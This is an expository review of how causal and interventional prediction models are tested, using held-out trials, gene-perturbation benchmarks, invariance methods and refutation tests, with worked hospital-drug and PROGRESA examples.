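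Off-policy evaluation is most trustworthy when software assigns treatments partly at random and logs the probabilities. For example, a website might show each visitor one of two advertisements and record that the one it chose had a 70% chance of being shown. The log is in effect a randomised experiment with unequal probabilities. The analyst knows the propensities exactly, and hidden confounding is impossible as long as nothing else influenced the choice.

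Even with a perfect log, nobody can evaluate an option that the software never chose. Sequences of decisions are also hard to evaluate because the probabilities multiply. If a rule makes ten decisions and each has a 50% chance of matching the log, only about one record in 1,000 matches throughout, and that record gets a weight of 1,024.

Schuler and colleagues found that estimates of a rule's value had little bias, but that choosing between effect models by estimated value usually led to worse rules than choosing by R-loss. They think this is because the value depends only on whether each predicted effect is above or below zero, and so ignores most of the information in the prediction. They recommend using estimated value to judge the final rule.

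### Clinical predictions under an intervention

Doctors often want to know a patient's risk under a treatment strategy that lasts for months, such as the risk of dying within three years without a transplant. Many patients in the records will have changed treatment along the way. Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, propose testing such predictions as follows:

1. Follow each held-out patient for as long as their treatment matches the strategy, and stop counting them when it no longer does.
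2. Weight the patients who remain by one over their probability of having stayed on the strategy, given their health up to that point.
3. Compute the usual measures of accuracy, such as calibration and the AUC, with these weights.

If a patient's health gives them an 80% chance of remaining untreated each month, their chance of still being untreated after three months is 0.8³ = 0.51. A patient who is still untreated at that point is counted as about two patients (1/0.51), to also represent someone equally ill who started treatment. Keogh and van Geloven applied this weighting to predictions that support decisions about who should get a donated liver.

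Such a test can show whether a model's average prediction is correct, whereas the scores for effects only show which candidate has the smaller error. In the drug example, model C predicts that 56% of patients would recover if all of them took the drug. The weighted recovery rate is also 56%, so an analyst who accepts the assumptions can conclude that this prediction is correct, even though 80% of the patients who took the drug in the raw records recovered. The test checks outcomes under one strategy at a time, so it doesn't show whether the model correctly predicts the effect for each patient.

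### What the weights can't fix

All these methods assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, and none can detect when that assumption is false. Suppose model C is true but the hospital never recorded severity. Half the patients took the drug, so every propensity appears to be 0.5, and the pseudo-outcomes average 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40. The doubly robust score then ranks a predicted effect of +0.40 above the correct −0.08 by a margin of 0.23. If severity had been recorded, the score would have ranked −0.08 higher by the same margin.

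More records would make the analyst more confident in this wrong choice. A sensitivity analysis can show how much hidden confounding it would take to change the ranking, but not how much there is. The three comparison studies can't help either, because their data were built so that adjusting for the recorded characteristics removed all confounding. They show how well the scores work when the scores' main assumption is true.

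Small propensities make the weighted average less precise, even without hidden confounding. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 take the drug, and the 50 severe cases among them carry half the total weight. By a standard approximation, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average from 180 patients. If doctors gave the drug to 99% of mild cases and 1% of severe ones, five severe cases would carry half the weight, and the weighted average would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 20 patients.

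Analysts often limit the weights by raising every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. With a threshold of 0.2 in the original example, each severe patient counts as 5 instead of 10, and the weighted recovery rate becomes 66% instead of 56%. Mahajan and colleagues tried several such adjustments, including one that switches to a plug-in estimate for patients with tiny propensities. None improved significantly on the plain doubly robust score.

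The best of several models can still be bad. If every candidate predicts that a harmful drug helps, one of them will have the lowest score, and a set guaranteed to contain the best candidate will contain only wrong ones. A partial remedy is to add very simple candidates, such as one that predicts no effect for anyone and one that predicts the same average effect for everyone. If a complicated model doesn't clearly beat these, the data don't justify using it to treat patients differently.

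### When most cases leave no trace

Weights can make a few patients stand in for many, but they can't create records of cases nobody observed. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel shows how serious this problem can be when people's own choices generate the data, as on a website that recommends films. People rate only films they have chosen to watch, and a few popular films get most of the ratings, but the aim is to predict how any user would rate any film.

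Suppose a rating depends on how much a person likes action and romance, and on how much of each the film contains:

rating = (liking for action × action in film) + (liking for romance × romance in film)

An obscure film has one rating, a 4, from someone whose taste for action is 1 and for romance is 0. So the film's action score must be 4, but its romance score could be anything. For someone with the opposite tastes, one model might predict a rating of 1 and another a 5, and both would fit the data perfectly. Reweighting the one rating doesn't help, because it contains no information about the film's romance score.

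With more traits, each film needs more ratings, from people with sufficiently different tastes. Nickel assumes that people choose what to rate, that the ratings are heavily concentrated on a few items, and that the true pattern is too complex for sparse ratings to determine. Under these assumptions, Nickel proves that, with high probability, no method of estimating risk is valid for most of the domain, including methods that use causal inference to correct for how the data arose.

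Nickel illustrates the result with MovieLens, a collection of film ratings often used to test recommender systems. As the number of assumed traits grows, a smaller part of the collection has enough ratings to determine them. The result doesn't rule out a valid test on popular films, and someone who knew that a single trait was enough could test much more of the collection. But to confirm that assumption, the MovieLens website would have to get ratings for obscure films from people who would not have chosen to watch them.

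## How should experimental data be split for testing?

MovieLens could get the missing ratings by paying people to watch films picked at random. Similarly, a hospital can run a trial in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug. The patients who get it are then a random sample of everyone in the trial, so their outcomes come from p(y | do(x)), and a held-out test on them evaluates the model under the intervention.

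The guarantee for a held-out test still covers only the distribution that the test cases come from, so the claim that the score supports depends on which data the analyst holds out.

| Held out | What the score estimates | Sample size for that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Error for new people from the same population, under the same treatments | Number of participants |
| A whole trial arm | Error for one policy that the model never saw | One policy |
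| Whole interventions | Error for new interventions of the same kind | Number of interventions |
| Sites or environments | Error in new places or conditions | Number of sites or conditions |

### Holding out participants

Suppose the trial has 10,000 patients, and analysts fit their models on half of them and hold out the rest. If model C is true, about 56% of the held-out patients on the drug recover, compared with 64% of those not on it. The difference is −0.08, with a 95% interval of about ±0.027, which rules out model A's +0.40 and model B's 0. The hospital gave every patient a 0.5 probability of getting the drug, so the propensities are known, and weighted errors and pseudo-outcomes are valid even if nobody recorded severity.

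If the hospital only wants this one average effect, though, it doesn't need a model, because the trial has already measured it. Long and Ha (2021) point out in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* that an experiment validating a model of smoking's effect on lung cancer would also make the model unnecessary.

Held-out participants are more useful for testing a model of how the effect varies between patients. That test needs more data, because if the hospital divides the 5,000 held-out patients into 20 equal groups, the interval for each group's effect is roughly ±12 points. The result also applies only to this drug, at this dose, in patients like those who joined the trial.

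### Holding out a whole trial arm

Governments often want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tested a model on such a problem. In 1997 Mexico started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, researchers compared 320 villages randomly assigned to it with 186 control villages.

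Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide whether to have children and whether to send them to school. They fitted the model only on families without a subsidy, both in the control villages and in the other villages before the subsidy began. They then predicted the subsidy's effect and compared the prediction with the trial's result.

The model could learn about subsidies from these families because school has a cost even when it is free: a child in class can't earn a wage. Let m be the family's other income, w the child's wage, T the child's available time and h the time spent at school. With a subsidy of s per unit of school time, the family can spend

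m + w(T − h) + sh = (m + sT) + (w − s)(T − h)

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidised family with a higher income and a lower child wage. If a child could earn 100 pesos a week, a subsidy of 30 pesos for full attendance puts the family in the same position as one whose child could earn 70 and whose other income is 30 higher. Child wages vary, so the data contain information about how such families behave.

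In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions tracked the experimental results closely. This agreement is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to build the model, because economists often adjust a model until it fits those data.

The predictions rely on families treating subsidy money like a child's earnings. Todd and Wolpin could not let the model treat the two differently, because they fitted it without data on subsidised families. They also assumed that control families didn't expect to join the programme later. Such expectations could have changed behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, and the model fitted both years about equally well.

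The model can also predict the effects of other policies, such as a doubled subsidy or a payment with no attendance requirement. The trial supports the first prediction more than the second, because doubling the subsidy raises income and lowers the cost of school, as the original subsidy did. A payment without conditions only raises income. The trial measured the two effects together, so errors in the model's predictions of each could have cancelled out.

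Holding out half of an expensive trial may seem wasteful. According to Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, an ideal Bayesian analyst would fit each model to all the data, holding none out, and give more weight to the models that made the data more probable. But people who can see all the data may keep changing a model until it fits and then report only the last version. A penalty for complexity doesn't solve this, because it applies only to the version they report.

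In Schorfheide and Wolpin's formal version, a policy maker has tested one level of subsidy and hires two modellers to predict the effects of other levels. The modellers either see all the data and report how well their models fit, or see some of the data and predict the rest. In the second case, the policy maker rewards them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A modeller who thinks an outcome has a 60% chance and reports p expects a reward of

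0.6 · ln(p) + 0.4 · ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.6, so honesty pays. In a numerical example, holding data back led to better predictions for the policy maker. The best results came from holding back half the sample and showing the modellers only the treatment group or only the control group. The example uses two simple linear models, so it supports the practice in general more than it supports the figure of one half.

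### Holding out whole interventions

Hospitals can rarely run enough trials to estimate how often a model is right about new interventions, but biologists can run thousands of experiments on cells. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can switch off or turn down one gene in each cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. They can then test how well a model predicts the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in its training data.

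To test whether a model can predict the effect of perturbing a new gene, researchers must hold out every cell in which they perturbed that gene. If some of those cells are in the training data, the test only measures how well the model predicts new cells under an intervention it was trained on. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced a widely used neural network, used two experiments with more than 170,000 cells each, but only 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations. More cells per perturbation make each measured effect more precise but don't add any interventions.

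Test sets are even smaller. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested models on 24 to 210 unseen perturbations, depending on the data set. If these were independent draws and each prediction were either right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of ±28 percentage points for 24 perturbations and ±9 for 210.

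The tested interventions also have to be representative. Long and Ha re-examined an experiment on yeast in which biologists had knocked out 1,479 of 6,170 genes, one at a time. Earlier studies had used this experiment to test methods that predict which genes affect which others. One was invariant causal prediction, which looks for relationships that stay the same across conditions. Its five top-ranked predictions with a known answer were all correct. Only 6% of the gene pairs with a known answer showed a large effect, so the chance of five random guesses all being right is less than one in a million.

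But the biologists had mostly knocked out genes that they already suspected of regulating others. Suppose genes X and Y are correlated, and a method that can't tell which affects the other ranks both "X affects Y" and "Y affects X" highly. If biologists rightly suspect X, they knock out X and not Y, so the correct prediction counts in the method's favour and nobody checks the wrong one. Invariant causal prediction's first choice was correct, but it ranked the reverse third among about 38 million possibilities. For nine of its top ten scored predictions, no experiment had tested the reverse.

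Long and Ha therefore scored only the pairs in which biologists had knocked out both genes, about 2.2 million of the original 9.1 million. Invariant causal prediction now did worst of the four methods. Another causal method beat the lasso, an ordinary regression that keeps only a few predictors, by just three correct predictions. The new score is fairer, but it still covers only genes that biologists chose to knock out.

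If the tested interventions are not a random sample, a model's success shows only that it is right about those interventions. Eslami (2026) proves a version of this in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*. Even unlimited data on a set of interventions can't distinguish two models that agree on all of them. A test that compares only average outcomes also can't distinguish two models that predict the same average but different spreads.

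### Do complex models beat simple averages?

The GEARS study compared its neural network with baselines including one that predicts no change for any perturbation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a baseline that always predicts the average result of all the training perturbations, whichever gene the biologists perturbed. None of the deep-learning models they tested on unseen single genes consistently beat either this baseline or a simple linear model.

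Another test used perturbations of two genes at once. The seven deep models trained on all 100 single-gene perturbations and half of the 124 pairs, then predicted the other half. Five of them were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. Adding the two single-gene effects gave a much smaller error than any of the seven models.

On single genes, only a linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different type of cell consistently beat all the other approaches. Pretraining on ordinary collections of cells was only slightly better than starting from random numbers. Here, a modest amount of interventional data helped more in predicting interventions than a huge amount of mostly observational data.

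The average does well because many perturbations cause similar changes. If 90% of the squared change in gene activity is common to all perturbations, a model that learns only the common part explains 90% of it. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on ten data sets. A model's high score is therefore hard to interpret without the average's score for comparison.

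*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on whether it correctly predicts the direction of the largest changes for each held-out gene, then subtracts the training average's score. On cells derived from the human retina, a fairly simple method beat the training average by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). On leukaemia cells, it did no better than the average. The paper computes the interval by resampling perturbed genes instead of cells, which matches the claim about new genes.

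Huang and colleagues also show why the number of training interventions is not enough to judge the evidence for a new one. Suppose we predict that a new gene will have the same effect as the most similar gene in the training data. Let δ measure how different the two genes are, L how quickly effects can change with that difference, and v the error in the measured training effect. Then

(expected squared error) ≤ L²δ² + v

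Training on a thousand genes helps little if none of them resembles the new gene, or if genes that the model represents as similar have very different effects.

Researchers disagree about how to score these predictions. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common metrics reward uninformative averages, so simple baselines can look better than they are. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reported that its deep model beat leading methods in every setting tested. In contrast, *The Delta Gap* (2026) compared predicted and observed changes from one large experiment and found correlations of only 0.08, 0.12 and 0.21 for three deep models, while a simple linear method did better.

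*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including GEARS and the large perturbation model, on six data sets. A random forest that used standard descriptions of what each gene does performed best overall. Random forests combine many decision trees and are much simpler than the deep models. All methods ran with their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

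One of their metrics, precision, measures how many of the genes that a model predicts will change most are actually among those that do. Increasing the number of genes in this comparison from 50 to as many as 4,000 changed which model scored best in 86.7% of evaluations. For the other three metrics, the figure was at most 33.3%. Panagopoulos and colleagues trace part of the problem to software that copies a model's single prediction many times to match the number of real cells, then treats the copies as independent. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times too large.

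*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, since foundation models do better on some metrics. It recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. That advice seems right, but a strong baseline is still needed. A biologist who wants to know what is special about one gene learns nothing about it from a model that predicts the same response for every gene.

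### Leakage between related interventions

An intervention in the test data can seem new but be closely related to one in the training data. For example, CRISPR finds its target gene using a short piece of RNA called a guide, which can also have side effects on other genes. If researchers train a model on one type of cell and test it on another with the same guides, its predictions may reflect those side effects instead of the effect of the target gene. Testing with different guides for the same genes reduces this problem.

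Shared controls can also leak information. Researchers usually measure an effect as the average in perturbed cells minus the average in control cells. If the control average happens to be 0.1 too high, every effect comes out 0.1 too low, in both the training and test data. A model that reproduces this error then scores better on the test. Using separate control cells for training and testing avoids this.

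Including the perturbed gene can also inflate a score, because predicting that a gene will become less active after someone turns it down requires no knowledge of its effects on other genes. Panagopoulos and colleagues therefore leave that gene out.

The claim being tested determines how different the test interventions should be from the training interventions. Huang and colleagues hold out whole families of genes in some of their tests, which suits a claim about unfamiliar genes. Training on 10 mg and 40 mg doses of a drug and testing on 20 mg can support a claim about intermediate doses. A claim about new drugs would require holding out every dose of a drug, and perhaps every drug that works the same way.

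### Holding out environments

A model may also need to work in a different hospital. An analyst can test this by leaving all the records from some hospitals out of the training data, but this is a weak test of the model's predictions about interventions if those hospitals work like the rest. If doctors at a second hospital see the same mix of patients and prescribe in the same way, model A will predict that hospital's records well and still be wrong about the drug's effect.

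Suppose instead that only 30% of the second hospital's patients have mild disease, and that doctors there give the drug to half of each group. If model C is true, 44% of the patients who take the drug recover, compared with 52% of those who don't. Model A predicted 80% and 40%, so this test would show that model A is wrong.

*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) shows the same problem in engineering. Kraus simulated a plate made of a material whose stiffness depends on temperature and moisture. In the observational data, hot conditions were almost always dry (the correlation between temperature and moisture was −0.998). In the interventional data, a simulated climate chamber set the two independently. Each data set came from four tests. The table shows the models' mean errors in predicting the forces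 on the plate.

| Models learned from | Hot and dry | Hot and humid |
|---|---|---|
| Observational data | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| Interventional data | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The observational data included hot, dry conditions but no hot, humid ones. An engineer who tested the observational models only in conditions the data covered would probably have accepted them, but the worst model was off by 41.5% in conditions outside the data.

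The data included both temperature and moisture, so there was no hidden confounder. The observational data gave good estimates of the combined effect of temperature and moisture, but not of how much each contributed, because the data lacked overlap. With three times as much measurement noise, neither the observational nor the interventional data led to the correct causal graph in any of five runs.

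The models learned from interventional data also had errors that the force test missed. In hot and humid conditions, four of the five underestimated damage inside the plate by 23% to 29%, although their force predictions were within about 3%. The test therefore supported only a claim about forces. The study was entirely simulated, so it shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens with real materials.

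It can also be unclear how large an error in a new environment counts as failure. *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans, 2024) points out that a mean squared error of 5, or of 1, doesn't answer this by itself. The paper proposes simulating data for two environments from real records, training a model on one, and testing whether its estimate of the average effect in the other equals the known value. The simulation assumes that patients with the same characteristics respond in the same way in both environments, so it can show whether a method stays accurate with a different mix of patients, but not whether the drug works the same way elsewhere.

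### Can differences between environments reveal causes?

Invariant causal prediction uses differences between environments to look for causes. It relies on modularity: if a set of variables includes all the direct causes of an outcome and none of its effects, changes elsewhere in the system shouldn't alter how the outcome depends on that set. The method works as follows:

1. Take every possible set of candidate variables.
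2. Test whether the outcome depends on the set in the same way in every environment, and reject the set if it doesn't.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

If the true set of causes survives step 2, every variable reported in step 3 belongs to it. For the two hospitals, the recovery rates are:

| Variables in the set | First hospital | Second hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
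| None | 0.60 | 0.48 | Reject |
| Drug | 0.80 with, 0.40 without | 0.44 with, 0.52 without | Reject |
| Severity | 0.87 mild, 0.33 severe | 0.90 mild, 0.30 severe | Reject |
| Drug and severity | Same as in model C | Same as in model C | Keep |

With enough records, the method correctly reports that both the drug and severity affect recovery. But the hospitals differ by only about 3 percentage points in the severity row, and a test on a few hundred patients would probably miss this difference. Severity alone would then pass the test too, so the method would not report the drug.

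If the hospitals had not recorded severity, the method would reject every set and report no causes. If the hospitals didn't differ, it would keep every set, including the empty one, and again report no causes. It can also reject the true set of causes if the environment affects the outcome directly, for example because one hospital has better nursing.

*Causal Dantzig* (2017) proposed a related method that allows some hidden confounding. In the simplest case, Y = βX + ε, where a hidden cause may make the error ε correlated with X. Multiplying by X and averaging gives

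E[XY] = β · E[X²] + E[Xε]

If the last term is the same in both environments, it disappears when we subtract one environment's equation from the other's:

β = (difference in E[XY]) / (difference in E[X²])

Suppose E[X²] is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, and E[XY] is 1.5 and 3.5. Ordinary regression in the first environment gives 1.5, but dividing the difference in E[XY] by the difference in E[X²] gives 2/2 = 1, the true effect. If the environments are very similar, both differences are close to zero and the estimate becomes unreliable.

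Long and Ha tested both methods on simulated data with about as many genes and knockouts as the yeast experiment. The simulations had linear relationships and no hidden confounding, which should have suited both methods. When the outcome had a single, strongly correlated cause, the lasso ranked that cause first every time, and the causal Dantzig did so in 70% to 85% of runs. When the outcome's effects were more strongly correlated with it than its cause was, the lasso never found the cause, and the causal Dantzig found it in 35% to 46% of runs.

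Invariant causal prediction usually identified no causes in the harder simulations, and it scored no better than a random shuffle of the variables that the lasso had picked. The method is conservative, which protects against false claims, but it may identify few causes when there are thousands of variables and only one experiment per gene.

### Which actions count as the intervention?

Even with the right split, a test requires agreement that the intervention was carried out. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A too and asks him to try again. When Omar finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she considers her prediction confirmed.

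But under Sofia's rule, only actions that don't change A count as interventions on B, so her prediction would come true even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no rule for matching actions to interventions can satisfy four natural requirements and also allow models to be refuted. They discuss five rules that allow refutation but may break one or more of the requirements.

A similar problem arises in gene experiments, because attempts to turn a gene down sometimes fail. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not exclude perturbations that failed to affect their target gene, and they list this as a limitation. Excluding them would be fair if the researchers set the rule in advance and looked only at the target gene's activity. Excluding perturbations because *other* genes responded unexpectedly would repeat Sofia's mistake.

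In a drug trial, some patients don't take what the doctor prescribes. Suppose model C is true, but half of the severely ill patients in the drug group never start the drug. If an analyst excludes them, two-thirds of the remaining drug group have mild disease, and 66% recover, compared with 64% of the control group, so a harmful drug looks slightly helpful.

If the analyst keeps everyone in the group the coin assigned them to, 58% of the drug group recover, and the difference is −0.06. This is the effect of prescribing the drug, while −0.08 is the effect of everyone taking it. An analyst who used −0.06 to test predictions about taking the drug would wrongly reject a model that correctly predicts −0.08.

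## Which wrong causal models can be rejected without an experiment?

Many hospitals have no prospect of a trial, but they can use their ordinary records to reject any causal model that implies a pattern the records don't show. Observational data like these can't confirm a model that fits them, because a model with a different effect can imply exactly the same records.

### Independences that a graph implies

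Suppose an analyst draws the graph severity → drug → recovery, with no arrow from severity to recovery. Under this graph, severity affects recovery only by influencing who gets the drug. Mild and severe cases should then recover equally often among patients who took the drug, and also among those who didn't. This is called conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a patient took the drug, knowing how severe the case is doesn't help predict recovery. If model C is true, 86% of mild patients on the drug recover but only 26% of severe ones, so the analyst can reject the graph using the records.

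If the analyst adds the missing arrow, the graph links every pair of variables. It then implies no independence that the records could contradict, so it fits any data. The graph in which the drug affects severity also fits any data, although the two graphs imply effects with opposite signs. This kind of test can therefore reject only graphs that leave out at least one arrow.

Graphs with missing arrows can also be indistinguishable. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, then X and Y are independent among cases with the same Z. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if Z affects both X and Y. Graphs that fit exactly the same distributions are called "Markov equivalent" (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026, *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*). If X and Y both affect Z instead, the graph implies that X and Y are independent overall, which data can contradict.

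It is harder to draw conclusions from an independence that a graph does not imply. In an example from Kugler and colleagues, X₁ raises X₂, and

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + noise

X₂ lowers X₃, but X₁ raises both. If all the noise terms have the same variance, the two influences cancel and X₂ and X₃ have zero correlation, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that X₂ has no effect on X₃. Many methods rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. Nobody can test this assumption with observational data.

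### How many failed tests are too many?

A graph with a dozen variables can imply many independences, and some will fail in real data even if the graph is roughly right. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) checked accepted graphs for three data sets. Their tests rejected 8% of the implied independences for proteins in human immune cells, 50% for car models and 22% for the response times of cloud software. If the graphs were right, tests with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate should have rejected about 5%, but no general test of conditional independence keeps to its nominal rate for every distribution.

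The paper therefore compares each graph with chance. It keeps the graph's arrows, shuffles the names of the variables many times, and counts how many implied independences fail for each shuffled version. For the protein graph, about 3% of the shuffled versions had no more failures than the original. For the other two graphs, almost none did.

Before this comparison, they check whether the graph could fail it. If a graph links every pair of variables, every shuffled version fits equally well, so the comparison is pointless. It is also pointless for severity → drug → recovery. This graph implies only that severity and recovery are independent given the drug, and two of the six possible arrangements, the original and its reverse, imply the same thing. At least a third of the shuffled versions will therefore always fit as well as the original, so it can never beat 95% of them.

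Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes their test "corroborated (but not verified)". They reject a graph that doesn't do clearly better than chance, so they can reject a correct graph when they have too little data. This happened in some of their simulations with 10 variables and 10 observations.

Two of the three algorithms used to infer a graph from the protein data did no better than chance. Passing the test would also be weak evidence for an algorithm that had used the same independences to build its graph. As with a held-out test, only the independences it had not used would count.

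### Tests that need no graph

Other refutation tests start with an estimated effect and change the data in ways that should have a predictable result. Suppose model C is true but the hospital never recorded severity, so the analyst estimates an effect of +0.40 when the true effect is −0.08. The table shows the test results for a large number of records.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure can reveal | Result for the drug |
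|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: shuffle the record of who took the drug | No effect | A coding error, or a method that finds effects in noise | 0 |
| Random cause: invent an unrelated variable and adjust for it | Same estimate | An unstable method | +0.40 |
| Subset: repeat the analysis on part of the data | Similar estimate | Dependence on a few unusual patients | +0.40 |

The estimate passes every test despite having the wrong sign. Shuffling the drug breaks its link with both severity and recovery, so the placebo analysis can't detect the confounding. An invented variable is unrelated to severity, so adjusting for it doesn't remove any confounding. A random subset has the same mix of patients as the full data, so it has the same bias.

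Grünbaum and colleagues suspect that such tests are too weak to distinguish a correct model from a plausible but wrong one. They add that the developers of these tests have called for more tests based on expert knowledge.

A study of a computer game shows how much these checks can miss. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) examines whether fighting other players on the first day makes people more likely to return the next day. Among 1,280 paying players, 89% of those who fought came back, compared with 65% of those who didn't. But the players who fought had also been more active beforehand.

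Three algorithms, each run with seven settings, produced three different graphs in total, and all 21 runs estimated an effect of 17 percentage points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three graphs led to adjusting for the same single variable, whether the player had connected a digital wallet. Among the 1,170 players with adequate overlap, the estimate was 14 points. A placebo treatment had almost no effect, and the estimate stayed positive in random subsets. But when Dang and colleagues adjusted for all four characteristics recorded before the first fight, the estimate fell to about 6 points, with an interval from −3 to 14.

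They also simulated data with a hidden confounder and a true effect of 10 points. Of 900 runs, 96.7% passed the placebo test, the subset test and a sensitivity check. Every run that passed was wrong by more than 5 points, and the average error was 14. Increasing the number of players from 500 to 5,000 raised the share that passed from 76% to 98% but left the error almost unchanged.

The checks worked better when the recorded variables were enough to determine the effect. In those simulations, 85% of the runs came within 5 points of the truth. When the treatment had no effect, none of the 900 runs passed every check. Most failed at an earlier step, which rejects a graph if it leaves the effect undetermined. But in another set of simulations, where the direction of some arrows was ambiguous, only about 1% of the runs came within 5 points, and 99% of those that passed every check were off by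 more than that.

### Hiding variables instead of patients

A held-out test hides some patients from a model. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* proposes hiding combinations of variables instead. Dominik Janzing of Amazon Research co-wrote this paper and helped develop the permutation test and the other methods below for checking graphs and causal claims, so most of the evidence for these methods comes from their developers.

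Suppose one data set contains X and Y, another contains Y and Z, and nobody has recorded X and Z together. If the correlation is 0.6 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z could be anything from −0.39 to 0.99. A causal model can narrow this down. If X affects Y, Y affects Z, all relationships are linear and there is no confounding, then

corr(X, Z) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

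Anyone who later records X and Z together can check this prediction without intervening.

In this approach, each test case is a set of variables recorded together, whereas in an ordinary held-out test it is a patient. If a graph correctly predicts the results for many sets, it should also predict the results for most new sets, provided the analyst chose it from a small enough class of graphs. For graphs with at most one path between any two variables, the number of sets needed grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. The number of possible three-variable tests grows with the cube of the number of variables, so in a large system a small share of the tests can be enough.

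This guarantee assumes that the sets are a random sample, but researchers use whatever data sets exist. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal answer to this objection, but it reports simulations with 20 to 100 variables in which an algorithm chose its own tests. The resulting graphs had similar error rates on the tests the algorithm had used and on all possible tests.

The paper also argues that predicting the effect of an intervention is the same kind of problem. Let F indicate whether someone sets X from outside, and to what value. Predicting the effect on Z then means predicting how F and Z are related before anyone has observed them together.

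But ordinary records contain no interventions, so none of the hidden pairs can include F. Success on those pairs is evidence about interventions only if pairs with F are similar to them, and they may not be. If Z affects Y and Y affects X, the predicted correlation between X and Z is still 0.30, but setting X has no effect on Z.

### Leave-one-variable-out prediction

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, turn the idea into a test for algorithms that infer graphs. It works on a single data set:

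1. Choose two variables, X and Y. Run the algorithm once without Y and once without X.
2. Check whether the two resulting graphs together rule out a direct link between X and Y.
3. If they do, use the direct causes of X and Y in those graphs to predict how X and Y are related.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual relationship, then repeat with other pairs.

With z for the direct causes, the prediction in step 3 is

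p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | x)

The data without X provide p(y | z), and the data without Y provide p(z | x). The formula is right if X and Y are independent given z, and the graphs justify that assumption. Without an assumption like this, even the sign of the correlation between X and Y is unknown.

A prediction error is hard to judge by itself, so Schkoda and colleagues compare it with a baseline that replaces the direct causes with the same number of randomly chosen variables. In simulations with ten variables, predictions from the true graphs beat this baseline. When an algorithm inferred the graphs, those with more mistakes tended to have larger prediction errors.

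The results on real data were less encouraging. The table shows prediction errors for graphs from DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear relationships, and for graphs that scientists published. The baselines differ because the graphs use different numbers of variables.

| Data | DirectLiNGAM | Baseline | Published graph | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in immune cells | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
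| Biodiversity and productivity | 0.403 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.436 |

DirectLiNGAM did worse than the baseline on both data sets, which is a good reason not to trust its graphs there. The published protein graph only matched its baseline. Other researchers have disputed that graph, so it may be partly wrong, but the test may also be too weak to detect a good graph. A second algorithm, RCD, almost always linked every pair of variables, so it made no predictions to test.

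### Do graphs from different variables agree?

If an algorithm infers X → Y from one set of variables and Y → X from another, at least one of its graphs is wrong. A held-out test may not reveal this, because each graph can fit the data on its own variables perfectly. In *Self-Compatibility* (2023), Faller, Vankadara and colleagues look for such contradictions by running an algorithm on many subsets of the variables and on the full set. They score the algorithm by the share of cause-and-effect claims on which the graphs conflict.

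They tested RCD on 100 simulated data sets that met its assumptions. Graphs with more conflicts tended to have more wrong arrows, with a correlation of 0.52 after accounting for the number of arrows in the true graph. They then used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm. This gave the better graph for 68% of the data sets and the worse one for 28%, compared with about 48% each for a coin flip. The remaining data sets were ties.

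A conflict is evidence against the algorithm, but it doesn't show that any particular graph is wrong. An algorithm can find the true graph from all the variables and still contradict it when given only some of them. Faller and colleagues argue that it is unwise to trust the algorithm even in that case, where it happened to be right. They don't say how many conflicts should disqualify an algorithm.

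An algorithm can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In an example from the paper, an algorithm ranks the variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each one is. It draws an arrow from every variable to all those ranked after it, and assumes that every pair also has a hidden common cause. Removing a variable doesn't change the order of the others, so the graphs for different subsets of variables always agree, as they would if the algorithm ranked the variables alphabetically.

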